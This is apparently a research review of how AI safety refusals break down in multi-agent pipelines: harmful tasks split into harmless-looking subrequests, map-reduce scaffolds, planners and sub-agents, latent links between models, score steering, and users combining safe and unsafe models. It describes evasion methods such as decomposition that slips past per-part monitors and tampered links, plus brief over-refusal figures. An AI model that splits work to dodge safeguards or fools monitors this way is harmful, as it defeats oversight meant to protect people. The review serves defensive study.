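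In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured the effect of deliberately dividing a harmful task into smaller requests. Their benchmark has 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with audit records, for agents that can use databases, messaging and file storage. They gave each agent every task once as a single request and once as a series of smaller requests, six on average, clearing its conversation history between them.

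Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole, but only 5.5% to 16.6% when given them in parts. A task counted as refused if the agent refused any part of it, so the refusal rate per call was even lower (about 3% at most, if refusals were independent). The six agents fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks, but 42.7% to 68.3% of the divided ones. Three monitors that judged each part separately passed about 97% of the parts, so they would have helped little.

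A small Llama model with its refusals removed accepted every undivided task but did not complete any of them. The aligned agents therefore supplied skills that this unaligned model lacked.

These rates are close to a worst case, because Kothamasu and colleagues wanted every part to look harmless. A scaffold that divides work for convenience may leave more of the request's purpose visible.

### How a map-reduce scaffold changed the question

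*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested ordinary scaffolds with six models from early 2026. The four benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed), and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones (XSTest combined with OR-Bench). Gringras collected 62,808 responses by running 2,617 items on six models in four configurations, and analysed 60,112 of them. Most of the excluded responses came from the wrong version of Gemini.

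| Configuration | How it handles a question | Safe answers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call answers the full question | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | One agent reasons in steps and can use simple tools | 75.1% | −0.8 |
| Multi-agent | A critic reviews the answer, and the first agent may revise it | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | Separate calls answer sub-questions, and a final call combines the results | 68.6% | −7.3 |

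Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. The plan treated scores within two points of each other as equivalent, so ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold count as equivalent to direct use. For XSTest and OR-Bench, software removed signs of the model and scaffold from each response before a judge model scored it. A program scored the other 81% of responses by comparing the chosen option with an answer key.

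After registration, Gringras replaced the original sycophancy questions because they turned out to test factual knowledge, and also switched to a different regression model. Claude Opus 4.6 was both a test subject and the main model used to build the test software. Without its results, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points.

In a map-reduce scaffold, a model first breaks the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, each answer one sub-question. A final call receives the original question and the workers' answers, then chooses a response. In a sample that Gringras logged, 75 of the 150 questions entering the scaffold had multiple-choice options, but only 8 of the 423 worker calls contained any.

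This matters for a benchmark like BBQ, where the right answer is often that the passage doesn't say who did something. A worker that never receives that option may name somebody, and the final call may accept the name. DeepSeek V3.2 gave biased answers to 2.7% of such questions when asked directly and to 28.9% through map-reduce.

To measure how much of the loss came from the missing options, Gringras restored the options for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA and told the workers to consider them.

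| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, this recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or 60%. The added instruction may explain part of this recovery. The remaining 40% could be due to other missing context or to poor reasoning when the final call combined the pieces.

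I think the trouble starts when workers answer one question and the final call has to turn their answers into a reply to another. The number of calls doesn't seem to be the problem. In a separate experiment, three calls each received the whole question and a fourth combined their answers, and the models got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers right, exactly as many as with direct calls. Leaving out the list of options doesn't always hurt either. Models that received the whole question without options scored higher on BBQ (99.2% against 94.3%) and TruthfulQA (85.0% against 79.3%), although a judge model graded those answers and its grading may have been more lenient than the answer key.

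The 7.3-point drop is therefore real for anyone who builds a product this way, but it's weak evidence that dividing requests makes models less likely to refuse harmful ones, because only 125 of the 2,617 items were requests that a model should refuse. On the benchmark that contains those items, map-reduce raised the score by 8.4 points. Three quarters of that benchmark consists of harmless requests, so a model can gain points by refusing fewer requests of both kinds. GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, and Llama 4's refusals of harmful ones fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

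The averages also hide large differences between models. Map-reduce lowered the overall scores of Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek by about 15 points each and left Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro almost unchanged. On the sycophancy questions, Opus resisted the user's opinion 49.0% of the time when asked directly and 32.2% of the time through map-reduce, while Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Developers can avoid some of the damage by passing the original question to every worker. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold cut accuracy by 28 points. A version that also gave workers the original question, built with LangChain, a common framework for such systems, cut accuracy by 4 points.

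### Harmful requests spread over files and sub-agents

*Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups*, from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, tests harmful queries spread over several files. It builds on *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, in which Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues argue that safety training often fails to carry over between inputs with the same meaning, for example when a request takes several messages instead of one. In some conditions of the ICML study, one agent read all the files, and in others it delegated the reading to sub-agents. The eleven conditions were built from five ways of dividing a query and these two arrangements.

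The results varied widely across the five models. DeepSeek V3.2 did badly with sub-agents, with a mean harmful-compliance score of 0.591 under one way of dividing the request. Gemma 4 31B became noticeably more compliant when a single agent read the files, but scored near zero in every condition with sub-agents. Qwen3.6-Plus resisted harmful requests in every condition.

Gemma's result suggests that dividing a task further doesn't always increase harm. It doesn't establish that sub-agents made Gemma safer, though, because a system can also score near zero by failing to put the pieces back together. In their own tests, Kothamasu and colleagues found that at least 68% of each agent's failures on divided tasks were execution errors, and the rest were refusals.

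Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, give the clearest evidence that lost context can stop a model from refusing. Their 300 tasks have harmless instructions, and the danger comes from what the agent finds on the computer or from the task's consequences. For example, an agent might be told to follow the steps in an email that turns out to be a phishing attempt. Working alone, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the tasks. When GPT-5 planned the work and Claude carried out the subtasks, the rate was 92.7%.

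Ding and colleagues then picked 43 tasks that Claude had consistently refused alone but never refused as the operator. They gave Claude three versions of each task, without the team around it:

| What Claude received | Tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | 27.9% |
| All the planner's subtasks, joined together | 79.1% |
| An instruction that Claude reconstructed from the subtasks | 86.1% |

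The 43 tasks were the ones where the team had made the most difference, so the gap would be smaller across all 300. Still, the second row shows that Claude usually went ahead even with the complete list of subtasks. The planner's rewriting had apparently removed whatever made Claude suspicious, and seeing the subtasks together didn't restore it. A monitor that collects all of a pipeline's sub-calls could have the same difficulty unless it also receives the original request.

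### Will the planner refuse?

The planner does receive the original request, so a developer might rely on it to refuse the request before dividing it. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, checked this by recording which member of a team stopped each harmful task. They built teams with three frameworks and used the same model for the planner and sub-agents within each team. The table covers AgentHarm, a benchmark of plainly harmful tasks.

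| Model | Framework | Stopped by planner | Stopped by a sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI Agents | 87.4% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | LangGraph | 78.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | Magentic-One | 3.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | OpenAI Agents | 5.5% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | LangGraph | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | Magentic-One | 0.0% | 81.9% |

The reply is well supported for GPT-4o with either of the first two frameworks. The team of agents built with LangGraph fully carried out 19.0% of the tasks, compared with 57.3% for a single GPT-4o agent, so the planner may even have improved safety.

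Magentic-One's planner, using the same model, stopped almost no requests. Arora and colleagues found that when the planner failed to produce a plan, the scaffold had no instruction to halt, so it called the sub-agents anyway. A sub-agent then refused about half the time. A planner's refusal protects the pipeline only if the surrounding code stops the request when the planner refuses.

The weaker model, Qwen3-30B, refused much less often as a planner, but refusals by its sub-agents made up much of the difference. AgentHarm's tasks are explicit enough for sub-agents to recognise them even when they are split up. On RedCode, a benchmark of risky code for agents to run, Qwen's planners stopped nothing and its sub-agents stopped at most 9.9%. GPT-4o's planners did little better, stopping 3% to 4%. A planner that refuses blunt requests may therefore be no help when the danger is in the technical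 details.

Arora and colleagues changed the model for the whole team at once, so their results can't isolate the effect of a weaker planner. Ding's team isolated the planner's effect by testing different planners with the same operator. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the operator, the choice of planner hardly mattered, with 92.7% of tasks ending in harm under GPT-5, 91.0% under OpenAI's o3 and 90.7% under Claude itself. With UI-TARS, a small open model that never refused, the rate was 92.3% under GPT-5 and 83.3% under Claude. A more cautious planner can reduce harm somewhat, but in these tests most tasks still ended in harm. The instructions looked harmless, so the planner often had little reason to refuse at the start.

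Almost all the refusals in these teams came from the planner, before it had delegated anything. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in single agents. Some of the eight models it tested judged safety almost entirely at the start, and refused after beginning work in fewer than 6% of tasks. If the planner accepts a task, a later refusal is unlikely.

The size of the subtasks may also affect how often the planner refuses. Of 80 tasks, Ding's GPT-5 planner refused 5 when each subtask was limited to two steps on the computer, and 15 when it could hand over the whole task as one subtask of up to twenty steps. Ding and colleagues think writing a complete plan makes the risk more obvious to the planner.

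Safety training doesn't guarantee that a planner will refuse an openly harmful request. Kothamasu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each of their 253 tasks whole, and it divided all of them into subtasks. An attacker could also keep the full request from any aligned planner by planning with an unaligned model or by dividing the work by hand among several providers.

### Rules that no agent has in full

A planner that sees the whole request may still not know a fact that makes the request harmful. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, consider companies where each department's agent knows only that department's rules. In their main example, an engineering agent logs a bug fix in a secret project called Titan. A marketing agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, mentions the fix in an email. Only the engineering records mark the project's name as confidential. Both agents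 follow the rules they know, but the company breaks a non-disclosure agreement.

Wu and Gong call this a context-fragmented violation and define it by two conditions. Let $G_i$ be what agent $i$ knows, and let $S$ be a sequence of actions $a_1,\dots,a_m$. Every action passes a check against the knowledge of the agent that takes it, but the sequence fails a check against everything the agents know between them:

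$$\text{Verify}(a_k,G_i)=\text{allow}\ \text{ for every } a_k,\qquad \text{Verify}(S,\,G_1\cup\dots\cup G_n)=\text{block}$$

A check that uses only $G_i$ can't reliably catch such a violation, because a harmless sequence could look exactly the same to agent $i$. Better refusal training for the marketing agent wouldn't give it the information that Titan is a secret.

They propose sending policy information along with the data. A small program next to each agent intercepts its messages and tool calls, and attaches a signed tag to outgoing data. The tag identifies the source record and any restrictions on it. Before the marketing email goes out, marketing's program queries engineering's program to check whether that record may go to an outside audience. The reply is only yes or no, so marketing learns nothing else about the project. If an agent combines data from several sources, the result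 keeps all their tags. The tags depend on where information came from and not on its wording, so they still apply after a model has summarised "Titan bug fix" as "stability improvements".

Wu and Gong tested this on 200 invented workflows, 160 with a violation and 40 legitimate. Without the tags, eight models committed between 13.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 97.5% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the violations. With the tags, the range was 3.1% to 6.2%. The best models committed almost no violations when the data stayed within one department, which supports the idea that missing information was their main problem. The wide range without tags suggests that general caution also matters, although Wu and Gong note that cautious models complete less of their work.

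The tag system scored well overall but often blocked legitimate work. Its F1 was 0.95, against 0.85 for a GPT-5.4 monitor that judged single actions without information from other departments. But four fifths of the workflows were violations, so blocking everything would have scored 0.89. The published precision and recall imply that the tag system caught 154 of the 160 violations and blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate workflows, a false-positive rate of roughly 28%. The GPT-5.4 monitor caught only about 118 violations but blocked no legitimate workflows. In a company where nearly all workflows are legitimate, the tag system's false alarms would probably outnumber the violations it caught.

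Better matching might lower that rate. The system uses a small language model to match what an agent writes to the right records, and Wu and Gong trace the remaining violations to mistakes at this step. A plain rule-checker with full access to the data labels, departments and permitted transfers agreed with the benchmark's own labels on 197 of the 200 workflows. The same team wrote the rules and the workflows, so this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy in a real company, where someone would first have to write every relevant rule in a form software can check.

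The design also assumes that agents are honest and that the policies already exist somewhere in the company's records. It protects much less against a user who splits up a harmful request before submitting it, because the system never receives the user's purpose and so has nothing to tag.

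## Models joined through their internal signals

In the pipelines described so far, models pass each other text. This is slow because the sender has to write its message one word at a time and the receiver then has to process it. Some newer systems instead pass along the numbers that the sender computes internally. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that this can weaken refusals even when nobody changes the models.

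### Latent links

A latent link is a small trained component that converts one model's internal representations into inputs for another. If $h_s(q)$ stands for the sender's internal states on a request $q$, the link $f_\theta$ computes

$$z=f_\theta(h_s(q))$$

where $\theta$ stands for the link's adjustable weights. The result $z$ goes into the receiver's prompt in the place where a written message would otherwise be. The receiver then generates its answer from both $z$ and the original request, so it isn't short of context like a sub-agent that receives only a fragment of a task.

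Huzaifa and colleagues built three systems from small open models. In the two-agent system, a planner passes its internal states to a solver. The chain adds a refiner between them. In the mixture, two expert models pass their states to a summariser, which writes the answer. The researchers froze all the models and trained only the links, on 1,904 mathematics problems. The link in the two-agent system has less than 1% as many weights as either model it joins. For comparison, the researchers also ran the same models in the same roles but had them exchange text messages instead.

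| System | Harmful compliance score, text → link | Mathematics accuracy | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 → 31.1 | 51.5% → 65.3% | 2.65 → 1.96 |
| Chain | 3.2 → 31.7 | 58.3% → 59.5% | 2.30 → 1.84 |
| Mixture | 12.5 → 20.8 | 80.6% → 76.8% | 8.44 → 3.34 |

The harmful compliance score averages four benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100. Three measure the share of harmful requests that the system fulfils, and the fourth, StrongReject, grades how much help each answer gives. The mixture's StrongReject score fell from 18.8 to 11.8 while its other three scores rose, so its result is less clear than those of the other two systems.

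A developer who checked only speed and usefulness would probably have been pleased with these links. All three systems got faster, and accuracy improved in five of six comparisons on mathematics and science questions.

### Refusals that never start

To find out what had changed, Huzaifa and colleagues measured how likely the solver in the two-agent system was to begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. The probability was 0.84 with text messages, 0.94 with an untrained link and 0.29 with the trained link, so the drop came from training the link rather than from having one.

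The compliance scores fit this explanation. The solver scored 9.0 on its own, 8.5 with an untrained link, and 31.1 with a trained one. Training accounts for about 22.6 points of the 26.7-point gap between text and the trained link. The other 4 points or so come from losing the written plan, which had made the solver somewhat safer than it was alone, possibly because an aligned planner sometimes writes a refusal into its plan.

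The solver could still refuse. When the researchers forced its reply to begin with "I", the score fell from 31.1 to 9.6. Starting with "No" reduced it to 3.7, "Sorry" to 1.6, and a five-token refusal phrase to zero. Forcing the opening words is useful for diagnosis but a poor safeguard, since a product that began every reply with "Sorry" would presumably refuse many harmless requests too.

A few opening words can have such a large effect because safety training often changes little else. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) credits this finding to Qi and colleagues, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current language models this way. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces it to the way these models write each new word to fit the ones before it. A reply that opens with a refusal tends to continue as one, so training can produce refusals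 while changing little of the model's behaviour beyond the first few words.

Safety training can reach further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning* measures this with the suppression of each word in an unsafe answer,

$$\delta(t)=\log \pi_{\text{unaligned}}(y_t)-\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)$$

where $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability that a model gives to the word at position $t$, given the request and the answer so far. Between positions 20 and 100, ordinary safety training gave an average suppression of 3.3, and training in stages raised it to 9.0. If these are natural logarithms, the aligned model was typically about 27 times less likely than the unaligned one to write each of those words after ordinary training, and about 8,000 times less likely after staged training. A receiver trained in stages might hold up better behind a latent link, but Huzaifa and colleagues didn't test one.

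### What the link learns from harmless data

Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that mathematics training rewards the system for completing tasks but not for preserving refusals. That can't be the whole explanation, because the damage also depended on the training method. The original links had learned to make the receiver reproduce reference answers word by word. The team trained a second set of links on harmless mathematics using reinforcement learning, in which the system wrote its own answers and was rewarded for good ones.

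| System | Text | Link trained on reference answers | Link trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 | 7.9 |
| Chain | 3.2 | 31.7 | 19.6 |
| Mixture | 12.5 | 20.8 | 5.7 |

The links trained by reward did less harm than the original links in every system and gave better mathematics accuracy. In the mixture, they were also safer than text. Neither training method rewarded refusing. The difference may again come from the opening words, because a reference answer starts solving the problem immediately, and training on it word by word pushes the receiver to do the same. Rewarding a whole answer puts less direct pressure on how it begins.

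*Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested components trained to reproduce the internal states that the receiver would have computed itself. Even these components significantly raised compliance with plain harmful requests in 13 of 24 settings, by up to 24.6 points, although compliance fell in four of the eight Llama settings. A link can therefore copy a model's states well enough for ordinary work and still lose some of what the model needs to refuse.

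Deliberate tampering with the links made matters much worse, raising the average score across Huzaifa's three systems from 27.9 to as much as 76.9.

Huzaifa and colleagues then tried to repair the tampered links, again without changing the models. They alternated between harmful requests, rewarding refusals and penalising harmful help, and mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. Across nine combinations of system and tampering method, the average score fell from 70.3 to 4.8, well below the 27.9 measured before the tampering. Average mathematics accuracy returned to about its original level (67.4%, compared with 67.2%), but accuracy on the science questions was 33.6%, below the original 36.4%.

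The harmful requests used in the repair came from AdvBench, also one of the four test benchmarks. This made little difference, because the average over the other three is still only about 6.2. A more serious gap is that Huzaifa and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests after the repair. The only harmless requests in the repair training were mathematics problems, so a link could have earned high rewards by making the system refuse nearly everything else. The science results rule out the most extreme version of this, but they don't show whether the system would refuse a harmless question that sounds dangerous.

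The repair also needs access to the receiver's weights, even though it leaves them unchanged, because the training signal has to pass back through the receiver to reach the link. A developer who rents the receiver from another company would lack that access, so they couldn't use this repair or the joint training that Chen and colleagues used on their teams.

All of these models are small, with 1 to 8 billion weights. For the harmful requests, the prompt also instructed the final model to respond directly and completely, which may have raised the scores. The increase caused by training the links is better evidence than the exact rates.

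### Carrying a safety direction into an image generator

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result. They took a safety direction from a language model and moved it into an image generator, which greatly reduced the number of unsafe pictures. They needed no unsafe examples from the generator.

A safety direction is a difference between average activations, much like the harm direction that Karne measured inside Gemma. Poppi and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair describe nearly the same scene, but one includes something unsafe, such as blood. With $h_s$ now standing for the language model's average activations on a prompt, the direction is

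$$v_s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_s(\text{safe}_i)-h_s(\text{unsafe}_i)\right]$$

This direction can't simply be copied into another model, whose internal numbers have a different arrangement and scale. To translate between the two, the researchers ran 27,000 harmless texts through both models and fitted a map $T$ from the first model's activations to the second's. They passed the safety direction through this map and rescaled it to suit the target:

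$$v_t=\beta\,\lVert v_s\rVert\,\frac{T(v_s)}{\lVert T(v_s)\rVert}$$

$\beta$ is the ratio of the two models' typical activation sizes. Finally, they steered the generator by adding a multiple of $v_t$ to its activations on every prompt, much as Karne steered Qwen3Guard.

They tested four image generators on 4,703 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. An image counted as unsafe if either of two automatic detectors flagged it. The table gives the share of unsafe images when the direction came from Llama-3.1-8B. The number in brackets is FID, a measure of how much images made from harmless captions differ statistically from a reference set. Lower is better for both.

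| Generator | No steering | Random direction | Generator's own direction | Llama's direction, rigid map | Llama's direction, flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% (29.2) | 28.1% (31.8) | 8.5% (35.3) | 3.8% (34.4) | 11.0% (35.5) |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% (34.5) | 29.9% (36.6) | 9.6% (43.5) | 3.5% (49.1) | 12.4% (42.4) |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% (31.5) | 22.2% (42.1) | 16.3% (34.6) | 8.7% (43.1) | 17.1% (33.9) |
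| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% (31.7) | 17.1% (45.8) | 9.1% (42.1) | 0.2% (73.5) | 10.5% (42.2) |

The rigid map can essentially only rotate the direction, while the flexible one, a ridge regression, can also stretch it. A third map, a small neural network, gave results close to the flexible one's. All 36 combinations, which covered three source models and all three maps, produced fewer unsafe images than the unsteered generator. With the rigid map, between 0.2% and 14.1% of images were still unsafe, compared with between 10.1% and 18.4% for the other two.

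The lowest rate on Flux1-Schnell, 3.3%, came from Mistral-7B with the rigid map, but FID rose from 29.2 to 48.7. Llama's direction did almost as well on safety and reduced image quality far less. Larger source models weren't clearly better. The larger Llama and Mistral models tended to preserve quality better but left more unsafe images.

The random directions, used as a control, barely affected safety on the two Flux generators, so the large reductions there must depend on Llama's specific direction. On Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, a random push removed more than 40% of the unsafe images and made the harmless ones noticeably worse, so some of the benefit on those generators may come from disrupting the prompt. Z-Image-Turbo's 0.2% is hard to count as a success because its FID more than doubled. The flexible map is more convincing, since it beat the random direction in both safety and quality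 on these two generators.

Poppi and colleagues also tried the method on a video generator, Wan2.2, and report that the share of unsafe videos fell from about 75% to about 7%. The 75% comes from a run steered in the opposite direction, which presumably made the videos less safe, so the improvement over the unsteered generator is probably smaller.

Poppi and colleagues steered only the image generator's text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers that a separate part uses to draw the picture. In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, that encoder comes from the Qwen family of language models, so the direction went from one language model to another. That is a smaller step than "from a language model to an image generator" suggests. The detectors also look mainly for things like nudity and gore, so they wouldn't show whether steering prevents pictures that help someone commit a crime, which is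 where OpenAI's image safeguards were weak.

Poppi's map and Huzaifa's links were both trained only on harmless data, but for different purposes. Poppi and colleagues had already isolated the difference between safe and unsafe prompts, and used the map to transfer that difference from one model to the other. Huzaifa's links were trained to improve the receiver's answers, and nothing in that training required them to preserve its refusals. Another difference is that Poppi's steered generator still draws a picture, usually a milder one, instead of refusing, so the safety effect doesn't depend on how a reply begins.

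There is evidence that refusal can be transferred between language models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used a rotation to map a refusal direction between models with different architectures. Removing the mapped direction from the receiving model made it comply with more harmful requests, while removing a random direction mapped the same way had much less effect. This shows that the refusal direction still contributed to refusal in the new model.

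*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a refusal direction from LLaDA, which generates text by a different process from most language models, had no effect in Llama-3-8B. The paper concludes that the direction is specific to models of LLaDA's type. If the experiment used the direction without fitting a map between the two models, a simpler explanation is that the same coordinates represent different things in each model.

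### Adding a small model's scores to a large one's

An aligned model can also influence another through its output probabilities. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used these scores to give a large untuned model the effects of a small model's training.

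Their method, proxy-tuning, needs two copies of the small model, one with the extra training and one without. The difference between the copies' scores shows how the training changed the choice of the next word. Proxy-tuning adds that difference to the large model's score:

$$p(x)=\text{softmax}\left[s_{\text{large}}(x)+\alpha\left(s_{\text{small, tuned}}(x)-s_{\text{small, untuned}}(x)\right)\right]$$

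Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and Liu and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ in their main experiments. Suppose the large model is about to answer a harmful request and scores "Sure" at 3 and "Sorry" at 1. The untuned small model gives them 2 and 1, and the tuned one gives them 0 and 4. The combined scores are

$$3+(0-2)=1\quad\text{for "Sure"},\qquad 1+(4-1)=4\quad\text{for "Sorry"}$$

If these were the only two options, the probability of "Sorry" would rise from 12% to 95%.

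The experiments used two versions of the small model, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, one with the training that turned it into a chatbot and one without. Liu and colleagues gave the larger models lists of hateful statements and measured how often they produced toxic text. The untuned 13-billion-weight model did so 70.4% of the time, and proxy-tuning cut this to 0.1%. For the 70-billion-weight model, the rate fell from 67.4% to 0.0%. Meta's own chat versions of these larger models also scored 0.0%.

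The small model's other skills carried over less completely. On arithmetic problems, proxy-tuning raised the largest model's accuracy from 9.6% to 32.0%, but its own chat version reached 51.8%. Avoiding toxic text is an easier test than recognising a harmful request, and the comparison started from models with no safety training.

In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) tried a related method on models that already had some training. They gave TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, safety training that reaches beyond the opening words, and used it to steer models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Simply adding the small model's influence didn't work well, because a strong influence badly damaged the large model's mathematical ability and a weak one left it unsafe.

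Their solution was to vary the method with how much the models agree. On harmless requests, the small model can usually predict what the combined system will write, so the system chooses among words that both models consider likely. If those words don't include the large model's most likely ones, the system uses the large model's choices instead. On harmful requests, the models often diverge because the small model's likely words lead towards a refusal. The system then also considers words that only the small model rates as likely, which makes a refusal possible.

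Wang and colleagues tested whether models could recover after starting a harmful reply. When the first 20 tokens of the reply were harmful, the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 gave harmful answers 32.4% of the time, and steering cut this to 5.5%. For Vicuna, the weakly trained model from Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, steering cut the rate from 68.8% to 10.3%. Retraining Vicuna itself for the same purpose lowered the rate only to 26.7%, so borrowing the small model's training worked better in this case.

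Steering hardly raised false refusals in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. When a judge model classified the responses, the steered model wrongly refused 20.8% of XSTest prompts, compared with 20.0% before steering and 29.6% after direct retraining. Counting refusal phrases instead gives 30.4%, 26.8% and 49.2%, respectively. The larger Llama 2's mathematics score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%, but it generated text faster because the small model drafted words for it to check.

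Disagreement between the models acts as a kind of monitor, and it probably has the weakness that Karne found in other monitors. If a softly worded request gets past both models, they agree, and the system does not switch.

Both proxy-tuning and Wang's method need models that share a vocabulary, which often rules out combining models from different companies. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this by having the models predict single bytes of text, which all of them can do. A small OLMo 2 model improved the general performance of Llama-3.1-8B this way, but the experiment didn't measure safety. In *ALIGNBEAM*, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) translate a safe model's scores into the other model's vocabulary at every step, and a small judge model picks the safest of several continuations. The method changes neither model's weights, and they report that specialist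 models whose fine-tuning had weakened their safety refused substantially more often on adversarial benchmarks.

A developer still needs the large model's scores, which a provider may not share. When Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens and couldn't continue a partly written reply, so they could use the method only on multiple-choice questions. Proxy-tuning is therefore mainly useful to people who run open models and to companies steering their own models.

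## Models from different providers combined by one user

Few providers give the access needed to steer a model through its scores. But a user can pass text from one model to another with just an ordinary account with each provider, or with one account and a downloaded model. This can produce a harmful result even when every provider's safeguards work as intended.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, were the first to measure how much such a combination adds. They observe that many harmful projects mix difficult work that is harmless in itself with easier work that is openly harmful. A capable model with strong safety training will do the difficult part, and a weaker model that rarely refuses can do the rest.

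### The threat model

The user has a set of models $M$. At step $n$, the user picks a model $m_n$ from the set and a prompt $x_n$, and receives the output $o_n=m_n(x_n)$. The choice can depend on the transcript of everything so far:

$$\tau=\{(m_1,x_1,o_1),\dots,(m_{n-1},x_{n-1},o_{n-1})\}$$

A test $r$ gives 1 if an output is the harmful result the user wants and 0 otherwise. The user's strategy $a$ is then a rule for choosing the next step,

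$$a(M,\tau,r)=(x_n,m_n)$$

and it succeeds if $r(o_n)=1$ within a fixed number of steps. If $M$ contains only one model, this becomes an ordinary misuse test.

The definition needs some limit on the user's abilities. Without one, a user who could write the harmful result unaided could have any model copy it out, and the test would count that as misuse. Jones and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by fixing the strategy in advance and running it automatically.

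### What a second model adds

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether pairs of models could produce code with a deliberate security flaw. They paired each of five open models with each of three Claude 3 models and ran 300 test cases. GPT-4 judged whether the code both worked and contained the flaw.

They also ran two baselines, in which a single model either received the whole request or did all the parts in turn. The second baseline matters because dividing the work might help even without another model.

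| Open model | Alone, whole request | Alone, all the parts | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 42.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 31.3% |

Opus scored 0% on both baselines because it nearly always refused. Most of the open models nearly always answered, but often lacked the skill to succeed. Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, although neither got much above 3% alone.

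That pair is the paper's most striking example. The result for Mixtral and Opus is much weaker. Mixtral scored 25.3% alone and 31.3% with Opus, but the standard errors are 2.5 and 2.7 points, so the gain could be chance. With Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, Mixtral did no better than alone.

A person who can download Llama 2 can also download Mixtral, so 25.3% is a fairer starting point than 3.3%. The best combination in the table is Mistral 7B with Opus, and its advantage over the best open model alone is

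$$49.7-25.3=24.4\ \text{points}$$

This is still a large gain, but well short of the 39 points that the Llama 2 70B row suggests.

Jones and colleagues expect the problem to grow as both the weaker and stronger models improve. The code results support this better for the weaker model than for the stronger one. With Opus as the stronger model, replacing Llama 2 13B with Llama 2 70B raised the success rate from 4.0% to 42.7%. With Llama 2 70B as the weaker model, replacing Haiku with Opus raised it by less than four percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

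Combinations also did better in the researchers' tests on hacking scripts, explicit images and political posts aimed at simulated readers. For images, success rose from at most 12% for either image model alone to between 14% and 54% for the pair, depending on the set of prompts. Errors by GPT-4 can't explain that increase, because the researchers labelled the pictures themselves without knowing which system had made each one.

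All these models are long out of date, and the tasks were synthetic. A more basic objection is that later safety-trained models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. A user who can get such a task done by asking one model has no need to combine two.

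### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does with a given model than with the best alternative already available. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues take a weak open model with no working safeguards as the alternative. For a set of tasks $T$, they define

$$\Delta(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks the user completes with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model completes when asked directly.

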